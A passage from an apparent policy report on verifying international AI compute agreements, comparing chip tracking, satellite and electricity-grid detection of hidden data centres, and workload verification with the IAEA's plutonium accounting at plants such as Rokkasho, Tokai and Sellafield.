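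On-site inspection is rated highest overall, but it can also fail. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China, and that the scheme included deceiving inspectors during a visit. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should read equipment's labels and also check that it works.

All six methods depend on a list of where chips should be, and BIS does not have a good one. Its licence applications and export filings show cumulative shipments, not what a data centre holds today. Only one class of approved foreign data centres must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to create a central registry of serial numbers and owners, which would also make it easier to spot contradictions between reports. They doubt that every country would cooperate. BIS is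 also short of money and staff, though the Trump administration has requested $450 million for its fiscal year 2027 budget.

A treaty body could use some tested tools from export enforcement, but it would not have the same leverage. An American agency can attach conditions to the sale of an American product and refuse the next sale if the buyer breaks them. Under an agreement between the United States and China, neither government would be buying from the other on those terms, and chips made in China would never have been subject to American conditions. Each side would have to accept the same checks on its own chips.

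### Chips sold before any agreement

Factory tracking would not cover the chips that companies already own. Drawing on Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and trace 15.7 million of them, or 78 per cent, to an owning company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are listed only under Chinese buyers as a group, and about 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. More work would probably trace many of these, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for.

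Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates total sales from chip makers' financial results, then divides them among buyers using company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, which measure performance relative to one Nvidia H100, so one of Google's latest chips counts as 2.3. The estimates leave out chips smuggled into China, which an inspector would most want to know about. They also cover who owns the chips but not where they are, and an American company may keep its chips in Malaysia.

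Concentrated ownership makes AI chips easier to track. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so declarations from these five companies would cover most of it. Inspectors could compare the declarations with chip makers' reported sales and use any gap to decide whose records to question first, though a gap would not prove that anybody had cheated.

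Koopmanschap and Barten treat the million or so unaccounted chips as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. This limit is very generous, because a secret site of that size would be hard to miss. Colossus 2, the most powerful AI data centre on Epoch AI's list, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and needs 946 MW for its computing equipment alone. But a million chips could also be split among 100 sites of 10,000 chips each, or among 62,500 of the 16-chip clusters at which Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring. An estimate of the world total based on financial results would be impressive if it were accurate to within 5 per cent, but it would be of almost no use for detecting clusters that small.

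The survey's best-known figure, that Epoch AI had traced only 15 per cent of these chips to known facilities, is already out of date. It comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents then delivered. Koopmanschap and Barten apply the percentage to their later total of 20.2 million. If both counts use the same unit, the 13 sites held about 12 per cent of that total.

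By 3 December 2026 the list had grown to 96 sites, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* put the share at 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 79. The early figure mostly measured how far a small team had got, so it is poor evidence that chips are hard to find. Epoch AI also concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and its coverage is still mainly American.

Even so, the best public list is missing about half of the world's AI compute, although most of the owners are not trying to hide anything. Governments could do better, since they can demand records and have their own satellites.

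### Recognising a data centre from above

An AI inspectorate could buy the sharp satellite pictures that the IAEA could not buy in the 1980s. Epoch AI lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment on or around the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Its analysts also count the cooling units and measure their fans to estimate how much power the computers use. Where they had another figure for comparison, their estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of it. They have also made mistakes, once putting a Microsoft building in Wisconsin at an implausible 1.5 GW because they had misidentified its cooling equipment.

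These techniques work best when analysts already know roughly where to look. Epoch AI usually learns of a data centre from a company announcement, a news report, a database or a social media post. For example, it learned of Amazon's data centres in Mississippi from the *New York Times*. Analysts then searched satellite images of one county and found buildings that they recognised from their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana. They knew the company and the county, which is far more than the IAEA knew about Al Kibar before it was bombed.

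The approach has also worked in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of computing equipment. But that estimate draws on Huawei's disclosures as well as satellite images, and an undeclared site would have no such disclosures.

A computer program can search more territory than a team of analysts can. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a satellite-image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier found every data centre in its sample above 10 MW, roughly what 10,000 H100s need. It missed all four below that, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

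Four misses are too few to show that small data centres are undetectable. A classifier that could find half of them would still miss four in a row about one time in sixteen. The perfect score for larger sites is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many there were. If there were ten, for instance, a classifier with a true detection rate of only 74 per cent would still find them all about one time in twenty. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

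A test like this also has to use known data centres, so, like the list of six nuclear discoveries, it leaves out whatever nobody has found. The survey gives no rate of false alarms, which could matter more than the misses. A classifier that wrongly flagged one building in a thousand would be useless across a country with millions of commercial buildings, unless inspectors had an easy way to dismiss most of the results.

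Epoch AI's experience suggests more caution than the classifier's results do. Epoch warns that many data centres below 100 MW may be missing from its list and could add up to a significant share of AI compute. Its cooling model doesn't yet cover a standard type of Amazon building that can hold tens of thousands of chips. So software may be able to recognise data centres down to about 10 MW in an image, but a data centre probably has to be larger than that for somebody to find it reliably in an unfamiliar country.

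### Why small sites defeat the search

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as compute thresholds fall, finding hidden capacity will become intractable before the other two tasks do.

A lower threshold changes little for chips under monitoring. Inspectors know where each chip is, and if they cannot tell what it is doing, they can insist that the owner switch it off. They have to cover more sites, which raises the cost, but the method stays the same. Tracking new chips also becomes more expensive but remains feasible, at least while there are few factories. Simpler factories might eventually be able to make a dangerous quantity of compute. Koopmanschap and Barten reason that even then, a secret factory would be larger and easier to find than the data centres inspectors would be looking for at the same threshold.

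Smaller undeclared data centres are harder to find. They use less power, have less conspicuous cooling and employ fewer people, so inspectors have less to notice. They also resemble many more other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, the power used by about 100 H100s. At 0.1 MW, they find nothing on the outside of a building that would reveal a data centre, and millions of ordinary American businesses use about as much electricity.

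They conclude that sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them, but that the chances of detection drop sharply for smaller sites. They cannot rule out that a government could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They say little more about deliberate hiding and describe their uncertainty about it as large.

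By these numbers, satellites could help to enforce the speed ceilings in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, but Scher and colleagues' monitoring threshold of 16 chips is several hundred times too small for them to detect. Two of the eight proposals, *Keep the Future Human* and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, contain no measure for finding undeclared sites. *Keep the Future Human* might manage without one, because it has a high ceiling and a chip registry.

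Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies might reveal equipment that doesn't show up in pictures, since somebody has to install and maintain it. But Koopmanschap and Barten stop short of recommending that researchers concentrate on detection, because progress may be easier on the other two tasks.

### Searching through electricity records

Parshall (November 2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, is more hopeful about finding small sites. The paper examines whether a government could find clusters of as few as 16 H100s using its national electricity grid. Sixteen of these chips, with their servers and cooling, use about 26 kW, as much as 20 average American households. That practically rules out hiding them in a home, but they would stand out less in a business, since some 943,000 of America's 5.9 million commercial buildings use more than 25 kW on average.

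AI training runs day and night, which makes a hidden cluster easier to find. Electricity companies measure how steady a customer's demand is by its load factor, the average load divided by the peak. A typical business closes at night and has a load factor of about 0.5, whereas a cluster that never stops would be close to 1. In a sample of 796 buildings with an average load of at least 50 kW, Parshall found only six with a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. In a model designed to represent all American commercial buildings, there were practically none. A cluster with its own meter would therefore stand out, and inspectors could visit the few honest businesses that had similar load factors.

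Electricity companies already use consumption data to find hidden activity. Sacramento's public utility gave police who were looking for cannabis growers lists of customers averaging more than 3.8 kW. A 16-chip cluster uses about seven times that threshold. A utility in Washington State found unauthorised cryptocurrency mines in homes by watching for sustained jumps in consumption, and Malaysia's national electricity company used smart meters to detect 5,133 electricity thefts between 2021 and 2025.

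The largest precedent comes from British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing about 850 GWh of electricity a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that the theft involved about 4,000 sites, each using 20 to 40 kW. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the electricity entering parts of its network with the amount recorded by its customers' meters, and investigated the gaps. It also installed smart meters across the province, and theft fell by more than 80 per cent.

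This shows that a utility can find loads of the right size, but finding a hidden data centre is not quite the same problem. Comparing the electricity supplied with the amount metered reveals only unmetered use, and an AI developer might simply pay its bill. BC Hydro also introduced that comparison late, after theft had been falling for some time, so the smart meters probably account for most of the decline.

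Some clusters would not stand out in the records at all. For these, Parshall calculates how many premises inspectors would have to visit at random. Let N be the number of premises that could contain such a cluster, S the number of clusters in one training run, g the desired chance of finding at least one of them, and d the chance that a visit to the right place succeeds. The number of visits is

k = N × (1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)) ÷ d.

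Apart from d, this is the formula the IAEA uses to sample plutonium containers, applied to premises instead. Parshall puts N at roughly 235,000 for 16-chip clusters in the United States, sets g at 95 per cent and spreads the visits over two years.

| Size of the training run (FLOP) | 16-chip clusters needed | Visits a year if every visit succeeds | Visits a year if half succeed | Visits a year if inspectors do not know the cluster size |
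|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,112 | 48,224 | 39,966 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,649 | 5,297 | 6,748 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 267 | 534 | 804 |

The last column assumes that every visit succeeds. Larger runs need fewer visits because they need more clusters, and inspectors only have to find one of them. For comparison, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which inspects American workplaces, makes about 30,000 visits a year.

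By the same arithmetic, smaller runs are much harder to find. Parshall takes the 16-chip cluster from the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, which would ban training at 10²⁴ FLOP, but the smallest run in Parshall's calculation is ten times that size. A run of 10²⁴ would need only two such clusters over two years. With S at 2, the formula gives about 91,000 visits a year, three times as many as the workplace agency makes. Random visits could plausibly enforce a ban at 10²⁶ or 10²⁷, but they seem unrealistic for enforcing the draft's limit of 10²⁴.

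Assuming that every visit would succeed is also a strong assumption, and Parshall has no data on the success rate. Inspectors visited Tuwaitha twice a year while a weapons programme grew in neighbouring buildings.

The calculation also depends on how well electricity records narrow the search. Parshall tested a deliberately simple screen on 804 real meters, adding the load of an imaginary cluster to each and flagging any sustained rise in monthly consumption. It missed 17 to 26 per cent of the clusters it should have caught. Allowing for those misses would roughly double the number of visits. A better screen would presumably miss fewer, but nobody has tested one.

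More sensitive methods can produce too many false alarms. Training causes regular pulses in power use, and Parshall detected these in recordings from two research campuses. But the United States has about 200,000 local distribution lines, and one false alarm a day on each would add up to six million a month. A national system would need a false-alarm rate about ten million times lower, and the recordings are far too short to show whether that is possible.

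The two-year figure is Parshall's estimate of the longest training run worth starting under a strict agreement. If a run would take longer than that, a rival could start later with newer chips and methods and still finish first. The figure therefore serves as a deadline for detection, a little like the IAEA's conversion time. Without an agreement to slow progress, the same reasoning gives a limit of about four and a half months. A developer who had to finish that quickly would need several times as many chips, which would give inspectors more to find.

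Parshall's analysis excludes off-grid electricity and legal limits on the use of meter data. Those limits may be serious, since the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has sued over Sacramento's lists. Parshall also assumes inspectors can trust the meters, which makes sense for a government policing companies at home, but a foreign inspectorate would have to rely on data from the government it was checking. Satellites are less sensitive than electricity records but can be used without anyone's permission, so they may still be the better tool for an agreement between rivals.

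### How chips compare with uranium

Computer chips don't leave traces in waste and on surfaces like those that exposed North Korea's nuclear work. If the owner moves a chip out, inspectors who swab the empty room will find no sign that it was there. A data centre gives off heat and draws power only while it runs, and its heat and power use resemble those of hospitals, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines.

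Data centres also have ordinary uses, which makes hidden AI sites harder to identify. An undeclared large enrichment plant is suspicious in itself, so the discovery of Natanz was enough to start a serious investigation. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and most would be of no interest to an AI inspectorate. Inspectors who found an unfamiliar one would still have to establish what was inside.

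AI chips are easier to account for than uranium. Each chip has a serial number, and advanced ones also have a cryptographic key, so inspectors can ask for a particular chip, which they can't do with a particular gram of uranium. They can also count chips exactly, whereas measuring powders and liquids always involves some error. Uranium is also mined in many countries, and Syria's undeclared stock of 73 tonnes could supply a reactor without further help from abroad. No government can yet make frontier AI chips without an industry that outsiders can watch.

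If factory tracking worked, no new chips would reach hidden data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten say inspectors would then need to search only once, when the agreement began. The IAEA could never expect one search for uranium to be enough, because a state could always start again with fresh ore.

The chips missed in that first search could remain a problem for a long time, though. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff had to replace only about 0.45 per cent a year. Old chips normally become less important as much better ones replace them, but a strict agreement would slow this process. Parshall assumes that computing performance per dollar would improve by about 6 per cent a year under such an agreement, compared with 37 per cent now, so chips hidden at the start would stay competitive for longer. Every chip shipped before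 tracking begins adds to the stock that inspectors would have to find by searching, so a registry would be worth starting before there is an agreement to enforce. Export controls already give the United States a reason to build one.

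## Why nuclear accounting cannot rule out small losses

Even a state that has declared all its plants and plutonium may be unable to prove that none is missing, because inspectors cannot count plutonium the way they can count chips. The largest plants that handle plutonium as powder or liquid process so much of it that ordinary measurement error can be many times 8 kg, the IAEA's significant quantity.

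### How a material balance works

About once a year, the operator of such a plant stops work and measures everything in it. The operator then closes the books on the period since the last inventory by calculating

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory.

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the amount of plutonium a plant should hold according to its records, minus the amount staff find. Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 7,500 kg and ships 7,400 kg, including any that leaves as measured waste. It should now hold 400 kg. If staff find only 392 kg, the MUF is 8 kg. MUF can also be negative, in which case the plant seems to have gained plutonium.

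In a store of sealed containers, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and the IAEA treats any other result as a sign of a problem, such as a bookkeeping mistake. (The same would apply to a stock of AI chips, but not to the computations they perform.) The agency expects some MUF in plants that handle loose material.

Plutonium is especially hard to account for at reprocessing plants. The operator can measure it accurately only once the dissolved fuel reaches a tank, and even then the result depends on measuring the volume of liquid in the tank and analyzing a small sample. Some plutonium stays in the metal tubes that held the fuel, some goes into the waste, and some sticks to the equipment.

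Measurement errors can be random or systematic. If the 7,500 kg arrives in 100 equal batches and each measurement has a random error of 1 per cent, the errors largely cancel out, leaving an uncertainty of about 7.5 kg in the total. But if a badly calibrated instrument reads 1 per cent too high every time, the total will be 75 kg too high, and repeating the measurements with it won't reduce the error.

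### The smallest loss the books can reveal

Let A be the amount of plutonium that passes through a plant between inventories, and δ the relative uncertainty of the balance. The standard deviation of material unaccounted for (MUF), σ, is then roughly δ × A. If nothing is missing, MUF scatters around zero. In a normal distribution, 5 per cent of results lie more than 1.645σ above the average, so an alarm threshold of 1.645σ gives a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

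If some plutonium really is missing, MUF will scatter around the size of the loss instead. A loss exactly equal to the threshold would trigger the alarm only half the time. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the loss has to be another 1.645σ larger. The smallest loss that inspectors can expect to detect is therefore

E = (1.645 + 1.645) × σ = 3.29 × δ × A.

In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied this formula to Rokkasho, a plant in northern Japan designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Lyman (2005) recounts the calculation in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* Miller assumed an uncertainty of 1 per cent and one inventory a year, and found that E was 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities. These figures imply that about 7,500 kg of plutonium would pass through the plant each year,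 and that the standard deviation would be 75 kg and the alarm threshold about 123 kg.

A smaller loss could still trigger the alarm, and at 123 kg the chance would be even. But a loss of 8 kg would trigger it only about 6.2 per cent of the time, and the alarm would go off 5 per cent of the time with nothing missing. Inspectors would therefore learn almost nothing from the annual balance about a loss that small. Lowering the false-alarm rate to the 1 per cent that the IAEA generally aims for would raise E to almost 300 kg.

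The same formula gives the amount of plutonium a plant or store could handle between inventories before E exceeded 8 kg. The uncertainties below are those the IAEA expects for each type of facility.

| Type of plant or store | Expected uncertainty | Plutonium at which E reaches 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% | 486 kg |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1% | 243 kg |
| Separate scrap store | 4% | 61 kg |
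| Separate waste store | 25% | 10 kg |

Even a small reprocessing plant can produce too much plutonium for accounting to rule out small losses. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, put the output of a pilot plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, at about 300 kg of plutonium a year.

The IAEA's goal was to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium within a month, with a probability of 90 to 95 per cent. It couldn't do this at large plants, so it adopted a more modest goal based on the smallest loss its accounting could be expected to detect. It then left that goal out of the inspection criteria it issued in 1991. Some people saw the omission as a tightening of standards. Lyman suggests that it could also have hidden how poorly the accounting performed.

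Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, points out that the IAEA's expert advisers offered the original goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines, not requirements. The agency therefore broke no rule by missing them. Miller still thought it reasonable to judge safeguards by these goals, and a government that relied on the IAEA to warn it of a neighbour's bomb would probably agree.

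### What has changed since 1990

The IAEA still listed 1 per cent as the expected uncertainty for plutonium reprocessing in 2022. When an earlier edition left the figure unchanged, Lyman took that as perhaps the best sign that measurement had hardly improved. This is weak evidence, because the figure comes from operating experience in the 1970s and nobody seems to have revised it since. The IAEA (2022) also publishes target values for individual measurements, which it has updated regularly since 1993 using its own inspection records.

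Shirley Johnson, who once headed the IAEA's safeguards project at Rokkasho, provides better evidence. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) reports that in 2006 she considered an overall uncertainty of 0.7 to 0.8 per cent and concluded that the plant would still be far from meeting the 8 kg goal. At 0.7 per cent, Miller's figure would fall from 246 kg to about 172 kg. To reach 8 kg with one inventory a year, measurements would have to be about thirty times more accurate than Miller assumed.

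A more promising approach, called near-real-time accounting, is to close the balance more often, so that less plutonium passes through in each period. With Miller's throughput and an uncertainty of 1 per cent, the formula gives these results.

| Time between balances | Plutonium processed | E |
|---|---|---|
| One year | About 7,500 kg | 246 kg |
| One month | 623 kg | 21 kg |
| Ten days | 205 kg | 6.7 kg |
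| One week | 144 kg | 4.7 kg |

Plants cannot use full inventories to produce the ten-day balances that would solve the problem on paper. A full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, because staff have to empty the equipment, measure what comes out and resolve any anomalies, so a plant that did one every ten days would be shut most of the time. Near-real-time accounting therefore has to measure plutonium while it is moving through the equipment, which adds an error that the table leaves out. Rokkasho's operator could only estimate the contents of some vessels, and it built scale models to work out how to do so. Kuperman and colleagues cite an uncertainty of 6 per cent for one of the plant's monitoring systems, even on fairly pure mixtures. If the equipment held 100 kg of plutonium (an invented figure), that would be 6 kg, most of a significant quantity.

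Frequent balances also mean more false alarms. If each balance had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a plant that closed its books every ten days would have nearly two a year. Frequent balances are also better at detecting sudden losses than gradual ones. To notice a gradual loss, inspectors have to add up the results from many short periods, and the systematic errors add up too.

Miller also hoped for better measurement of plutonium in waste. The American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos and others have since developed improved neutron counters for waste drums. According to Lyman, these counters work best on pure, well-understood material, but waste is usually neither pure nor well understood.

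Miller's best-known example is a calculation about Rokkasho that has not been tested at full scale, because the plant has never run commercially. Rokkasho was going through start-up tests in 2005, and in 2014 its owner expected commercial operation to begin in 2016. The owner has repeatedly postponed completion, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026).

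### Plutonium gaps at Tokai, Sellafield and Cadarache

Smaller and older plants have had real discrepancies. In 1988 a plant at Tokai, north of Tokyo, began making reactor fuel from a mixture of plutonium and uranium oxides. Powder stuck to the insides of the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium. By 1994 the plant's material unaccounted for (MUF) had grown to about 69 kg.

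PNC, the operator, had worked with Los Alamos on an instrument that could measure the stuck powder without opening the gloveboxes. Its measurements had an uncertainty of about 15 per cent, or 10 kg on a total of 69 kg. So even if all the missing plutonium was in the gloveboxes, the IAEA could not use these measurements to rule out the loss of a significant quantity. The IAEA wanted PNC to cut the gloveboxes open, and PNC resisted.

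The dispute was still unresolved when the Nuclear Control Institute, an advocacy group in Washington, made it public in 1994. PNC then shut the plant, spent $100 million removing the powder and replacing equipment, and announced in November 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kg. As Kuperman and colleagues observe, that could still have been one significant quantity or more. Reaching this result took more than two years from the disclosure, while the goal for detecting a loss was one month.

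Tokai had a similar problem with scrap left over from decades of fuel research and production. Press reports in the mid-1990s estimated that the scrap contained 100 to 150 kg of plutonium. Much of it was too impure to measure accurately with the available instruments, which had an uncertainty of 10 to 50 per cent. In 1998 the IAEA announced a five-year programme to make the scrap more uniform so that laboratories could analyse samples of it.

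The largest gap came from the Tokai reprocessing plant. In January 2003, Japan announced that the plant had extracted 6,890 kg of plutonium since 1977, 206 kg less than expected. According to a report in Dawn, a ministry official said that about 94 kg had probably gone into waste water and another 29 kg had decayed into a different element, and the ministry denied that anybody could have taken any. A few months later, Japan reduced the unexplained amount to 59 kg, attributing 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the metal tubes that had held the fuel and 29 kg to decay.

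These figures add up exactly, which may be part of why Lyman distrusts them. Nobody could precisely measure the plutonium in the tubes or the waste, so it is unclear how Japan arrived at such exact numbers.

The 206 kg was strictly a shipper/receiver difference, the gap between what a sender reports and what the recipient measures, rather than MUF. Nobody can weigh the plutonium inside a spent fuel rod, so the power companies had calculated the amount from how their reactors had run. Ehinger and Johnson report that studies of Tokai's records found errors specific to each type of reactor. If the calculations overstated the plutonium in the fuel, some of the gap could be plutonium that never existed. Inspectors at Tokai now compare the fuel manufacturer's records directly with the reprocessing plant's and leave out the reactor calculations.

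A feed pipe at the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield, England, leaked dissolved fuel containing about 190 kg of plutonium and 19 tonnes of uranium for eight months before anyone noticed that something was wrong. Several safety instruments were faulty, and the first warning came in March 2005, when the company's safeguards staff spotted an unusual shipper/receiver difference. It took another month to find the leak.

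THORP's owner, BNFL, told a conference in 2001 that near-real-time accounting was fully operational there. In February 2005, with the leak already under way, BNFL described the plant's statistical systems as "the most advanced in the world". After the leak, BNFL's review found that the accounting system was not designed to track material in near real time. Lyman calls the earlier claim a bluff. Inspectors from Euratom, the European body that applied safeguards at THORP, also had access to the operator's data, and there is no sign that they noticed the leak sooner than BNFL did.

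Accounting revealed the leak when the faulty safety instruments had not, but nobody at THORP was trying to hide anything. The loss was also more than twenty times the significant quantity of 8 kg, and it still took eight months to notice. The same system seems very unlikely to have caught a loss of only 8 kg within a month.

When an old fuel plant at Cadarache in France closed in 2004, its operator estimated that about 8 kg of plutonium remained in the gloveboxes. In 2009, during the clean-up, the French Atomic Energy Commission announced that workers had already recovered 22 kg and might find as much as 39 kg. This surplus was as serious an error as a shortage, because the records had been wrong by up to 31 kg and Euratom had not corrected them.

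### What seals, cameras and design checks add

Ehinger and Johnson say the IAEA always knew that measurements alone could not reveal the loss of one significant quantity from a commercial reprocessing plant. A material balance shows whether the totals agree at the end of a period. The IAEA therefore added checks on how the plant operates at Rokkasho, which are meant to show whether plutonium is moving only where and when the operator says it is.

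Inspectors first had to check that Rokkasho matched its drawings. They traced the most important pipes and used a laser scanner to record the layout of rooms that nobody would be able to enter later. The plant has hundreds of tanks, and inspectors chose nearly 100 for closer attention and helped calibrate the most important ones. During commissioning, the operator had to cut away metal sheaths in the main measuring tank because trapped air was distorting the readings. If the sheaths had been left in place, they could have caused a systematic error in every later balance.

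The IAEA calls its seals and cameras containment and surveillance. If a seal on a store is intact, inspectors don't have to measure the contents again. Rokkasho has about 70 cameras and more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems. Radiation detectors show which way spent fuel is moving, and instruments in the tanks track the liquid as it moves between them. Inspectors also check the plutonium in process about every ten days and can visit at short notice.

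Checks other than the annual balance matter most for small losses. Suppose the balance has a 6 per cent chance of revealing the loss of 8 kg and the other checks together have an 80 per cent chance (an invented figure). If the balance and the other checks work independently, the combined chance is 81 per cent, nearly all of it from the other checks. The defence of safeguards at large plants therefore depends on how likely the other checks are to reveal a loss, and the published accounts of Rokkasho do not give that probability.

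Seals and cameras may not reliably catch small losses that the accounting misses. Kuperman and colleagues argue that a reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves and pumps for seals and cameras to cover them all. Reviewing the footage also takes inspectors a lot of time, and Ehinger and Johnson think the IAEA should use fewer cameras and more automated systems.

The checks are also not fully independent of the people under inspection. Inspectors at Rokkasho take samples with the operator's equipment, although the IAEA has added a system to protect and track its sample bottles. Lyman objects that the agency also has to share its on-site laboratory with the operator. Ehinger and Johnson instead describe the laboratory as shared with Japan's government inspectors, which would be a little better but still not independent of the state. Looking back, they recommend that the operator, the state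 and the IAEA each have their own instruments wherever possible.

Everyone involved agrees that Japan's cooperation was essential. Japan cooperated from the design of the plant onwards, but the IAEA still asked for some things too late, and adding tamper protection afterwards was expensive. At the older plant in Tokai, the agency found some improvements nearly impossible to install. An AI inspectorate would probably face the same problem, because many of the data centres it inspected would already be running when it was founded.

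### What a clean record is worth

Nobody has established that a state secretly took a significant quantity of material from a declared plant under IAEA safeguards. This is the best argument in the system's favour and fairly strong evidence against very large losses. At a plant like the one Miller described, the annual balance would have a 95 per cent chance of revealing the removal of 246 kg in one year.

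The record is much weaker evidence against small losses. Such a plant would get through a year without an alarm 95 per cent of the time if nothing were missing, and about 94 per cent of the time if 8 kg were missing. Even decades of balances without an alarm would barely help distinguish the two cases. The other checks add some assurance, but nobody can say how much without a detection rate for them.

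The record also comes from fairly easy conditions. No plant as large as Rokkasho has yet operated commercially under IAEA safeguards. Tokai's reprocessing plant averaged only about 270 kg of plutonium a year up to 2003, and Japan has shown little sign of wanting a bomb. The governments that ran secret programmes mostly worked at undeclared sites. Safeguards may have deterred them from diverting material from declared plants, but Iraq, Libya and Syria had no large declared plutonium plant to divert from.

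Lyman would rather have more false alarms than miss a theft, and compares them to the inconvenience that passengers have accepted at airports since the attacks of September 2001. An employee might steal plutonium without the government's knowledge, and a few kilograms could be enough for a terrorist group. But Lyman's later paper with Kuperman and Sokolow acknowledges that operators who get too many false alarms have been known to ignore them or even switch the system off. Lowering the alarm threshold would also do little to help detect losses through the annual balance at a large plant. Even with a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, an 8 kg loss at Rokkasho would trigger the alarm only about 23 per cent of the time.

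Inspectors judge a gap in nuclear accounts partly by what else they know about the country. In 2011 the IAEA found a discrepancy of 19.8 kg at an Iranian laboratory that had worked with natural uranium. That much natural uranium contains about 0.14 kg of uranium-235, roughly a five-hundredth of the agency's significant quantity for such material. The IAEA was still pursuing the matter more than a year later. The 206 kg of plutonium unaccounted for in Japan could have made some 25 bombs, but the agency never accused Japan of intending to divert any of it. The difference in treatment was reasonable, but it was based on Iran's history of secret nuclear work rather than on the accounts.

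## Checking what declared AI chips were used for

Counting the AI chips in a data centre does not show what they were used for. A chip can be in the right rack, with the right serial number, even if its owner used it for a month in an undeclared training run.

Some AI agreements could ignore this problem. A cap on how much computing power each country owns would require only declarations of ownership and a search for undeclared chips, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND. A rule about how chips are used would require more checking. In Daley's reference case, for example, inspectors would need to know whether a data centre had carried out a large undeclared training run.

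### What the owner claims and what inspectors compare

Inspectors at a known data centre have to check that the chips ran the computations their owner says they ran (workload verification) and that those computations add up to all the chips could have done (compute accounting). These checks correspond to correctness and completeness in nuclear safeguards. Baker and colleagues add two more tasks, testing whether the declared work obeys the rules and searching for hidden data centres. A government that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest of the four checks, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance that the weakest check would succeed.

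Inspectors also need a specific claim to check. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, by Amodo, a group that builds verification tools, gives two examples. One is that particular chips are running a model that passed certain safety tests, and the other is that a training run uses agreed code and data.

To test claims like these, inspectors would need the code, the data and the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). These are an AI company's most valuable secrets, and no government would hand them to a rival. Cryptographers have worked on this kind of problem for decades. According to Lawfare, one party can run agreed code on its private data and show the other only the result, with evidence that the right code processed the right data.

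One way to check what declared chips were used for is Confidential Computing, a feature of some processors that keeps data encrypted, runs only a program both sides have approved and signs the result. Another is a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that inspectors supply and operate in a room the chips' owner guards. The owner checks everything that leaves the room, which may be only a "pass" or "fail".

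Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and focused on large-scale work, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for several months. They describe three technical layers of verification and others that rely on staff and intelligence agencies. Each layer should in principle be enough for verification on its own, so that a second can catch what the first misses.

### Records signed by the chip

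In the on-chip layer, the owner's AI chips produce the evidence. This depends on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. When loading a job, the owner states whether it is training or inference (running a finished model to answer requests) and where in memory the model and data will be stored. The system software checks these statements against what the program does and issues a certificate with the chip's digital signature. The certificate could confirm, for instance, that a particular model came from particular code and data.

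Inspectors compare the certificates with the owner's declaration. If the two disagree, the declaration is probably false. The chip can also keep a protected count of the certificates it has issued, so a missing certificate would suggest an undeclared job. An invalid signature would suggest altered software or a faulty chip.

This layer gives the most direct view of code and data, and commercial versions already exist. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced forms of Confidential Computing, and the UK AI Security Institute has used some of them to pilot confidential safety tests with Anthropic. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model inside a protected virtual machine and publishes a list of the approved versions of the model and its standing instructions.

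These services are meant for customers who trust the chip's designer but don't fully trust their cloud provider. Under a treaty, the designer, the factory, the cloud provider and the user might all be working with the government under inspection. The security record is mixed even against weaker opponents. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security module that had a high official rating, and in 2024 Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's protective technologies.

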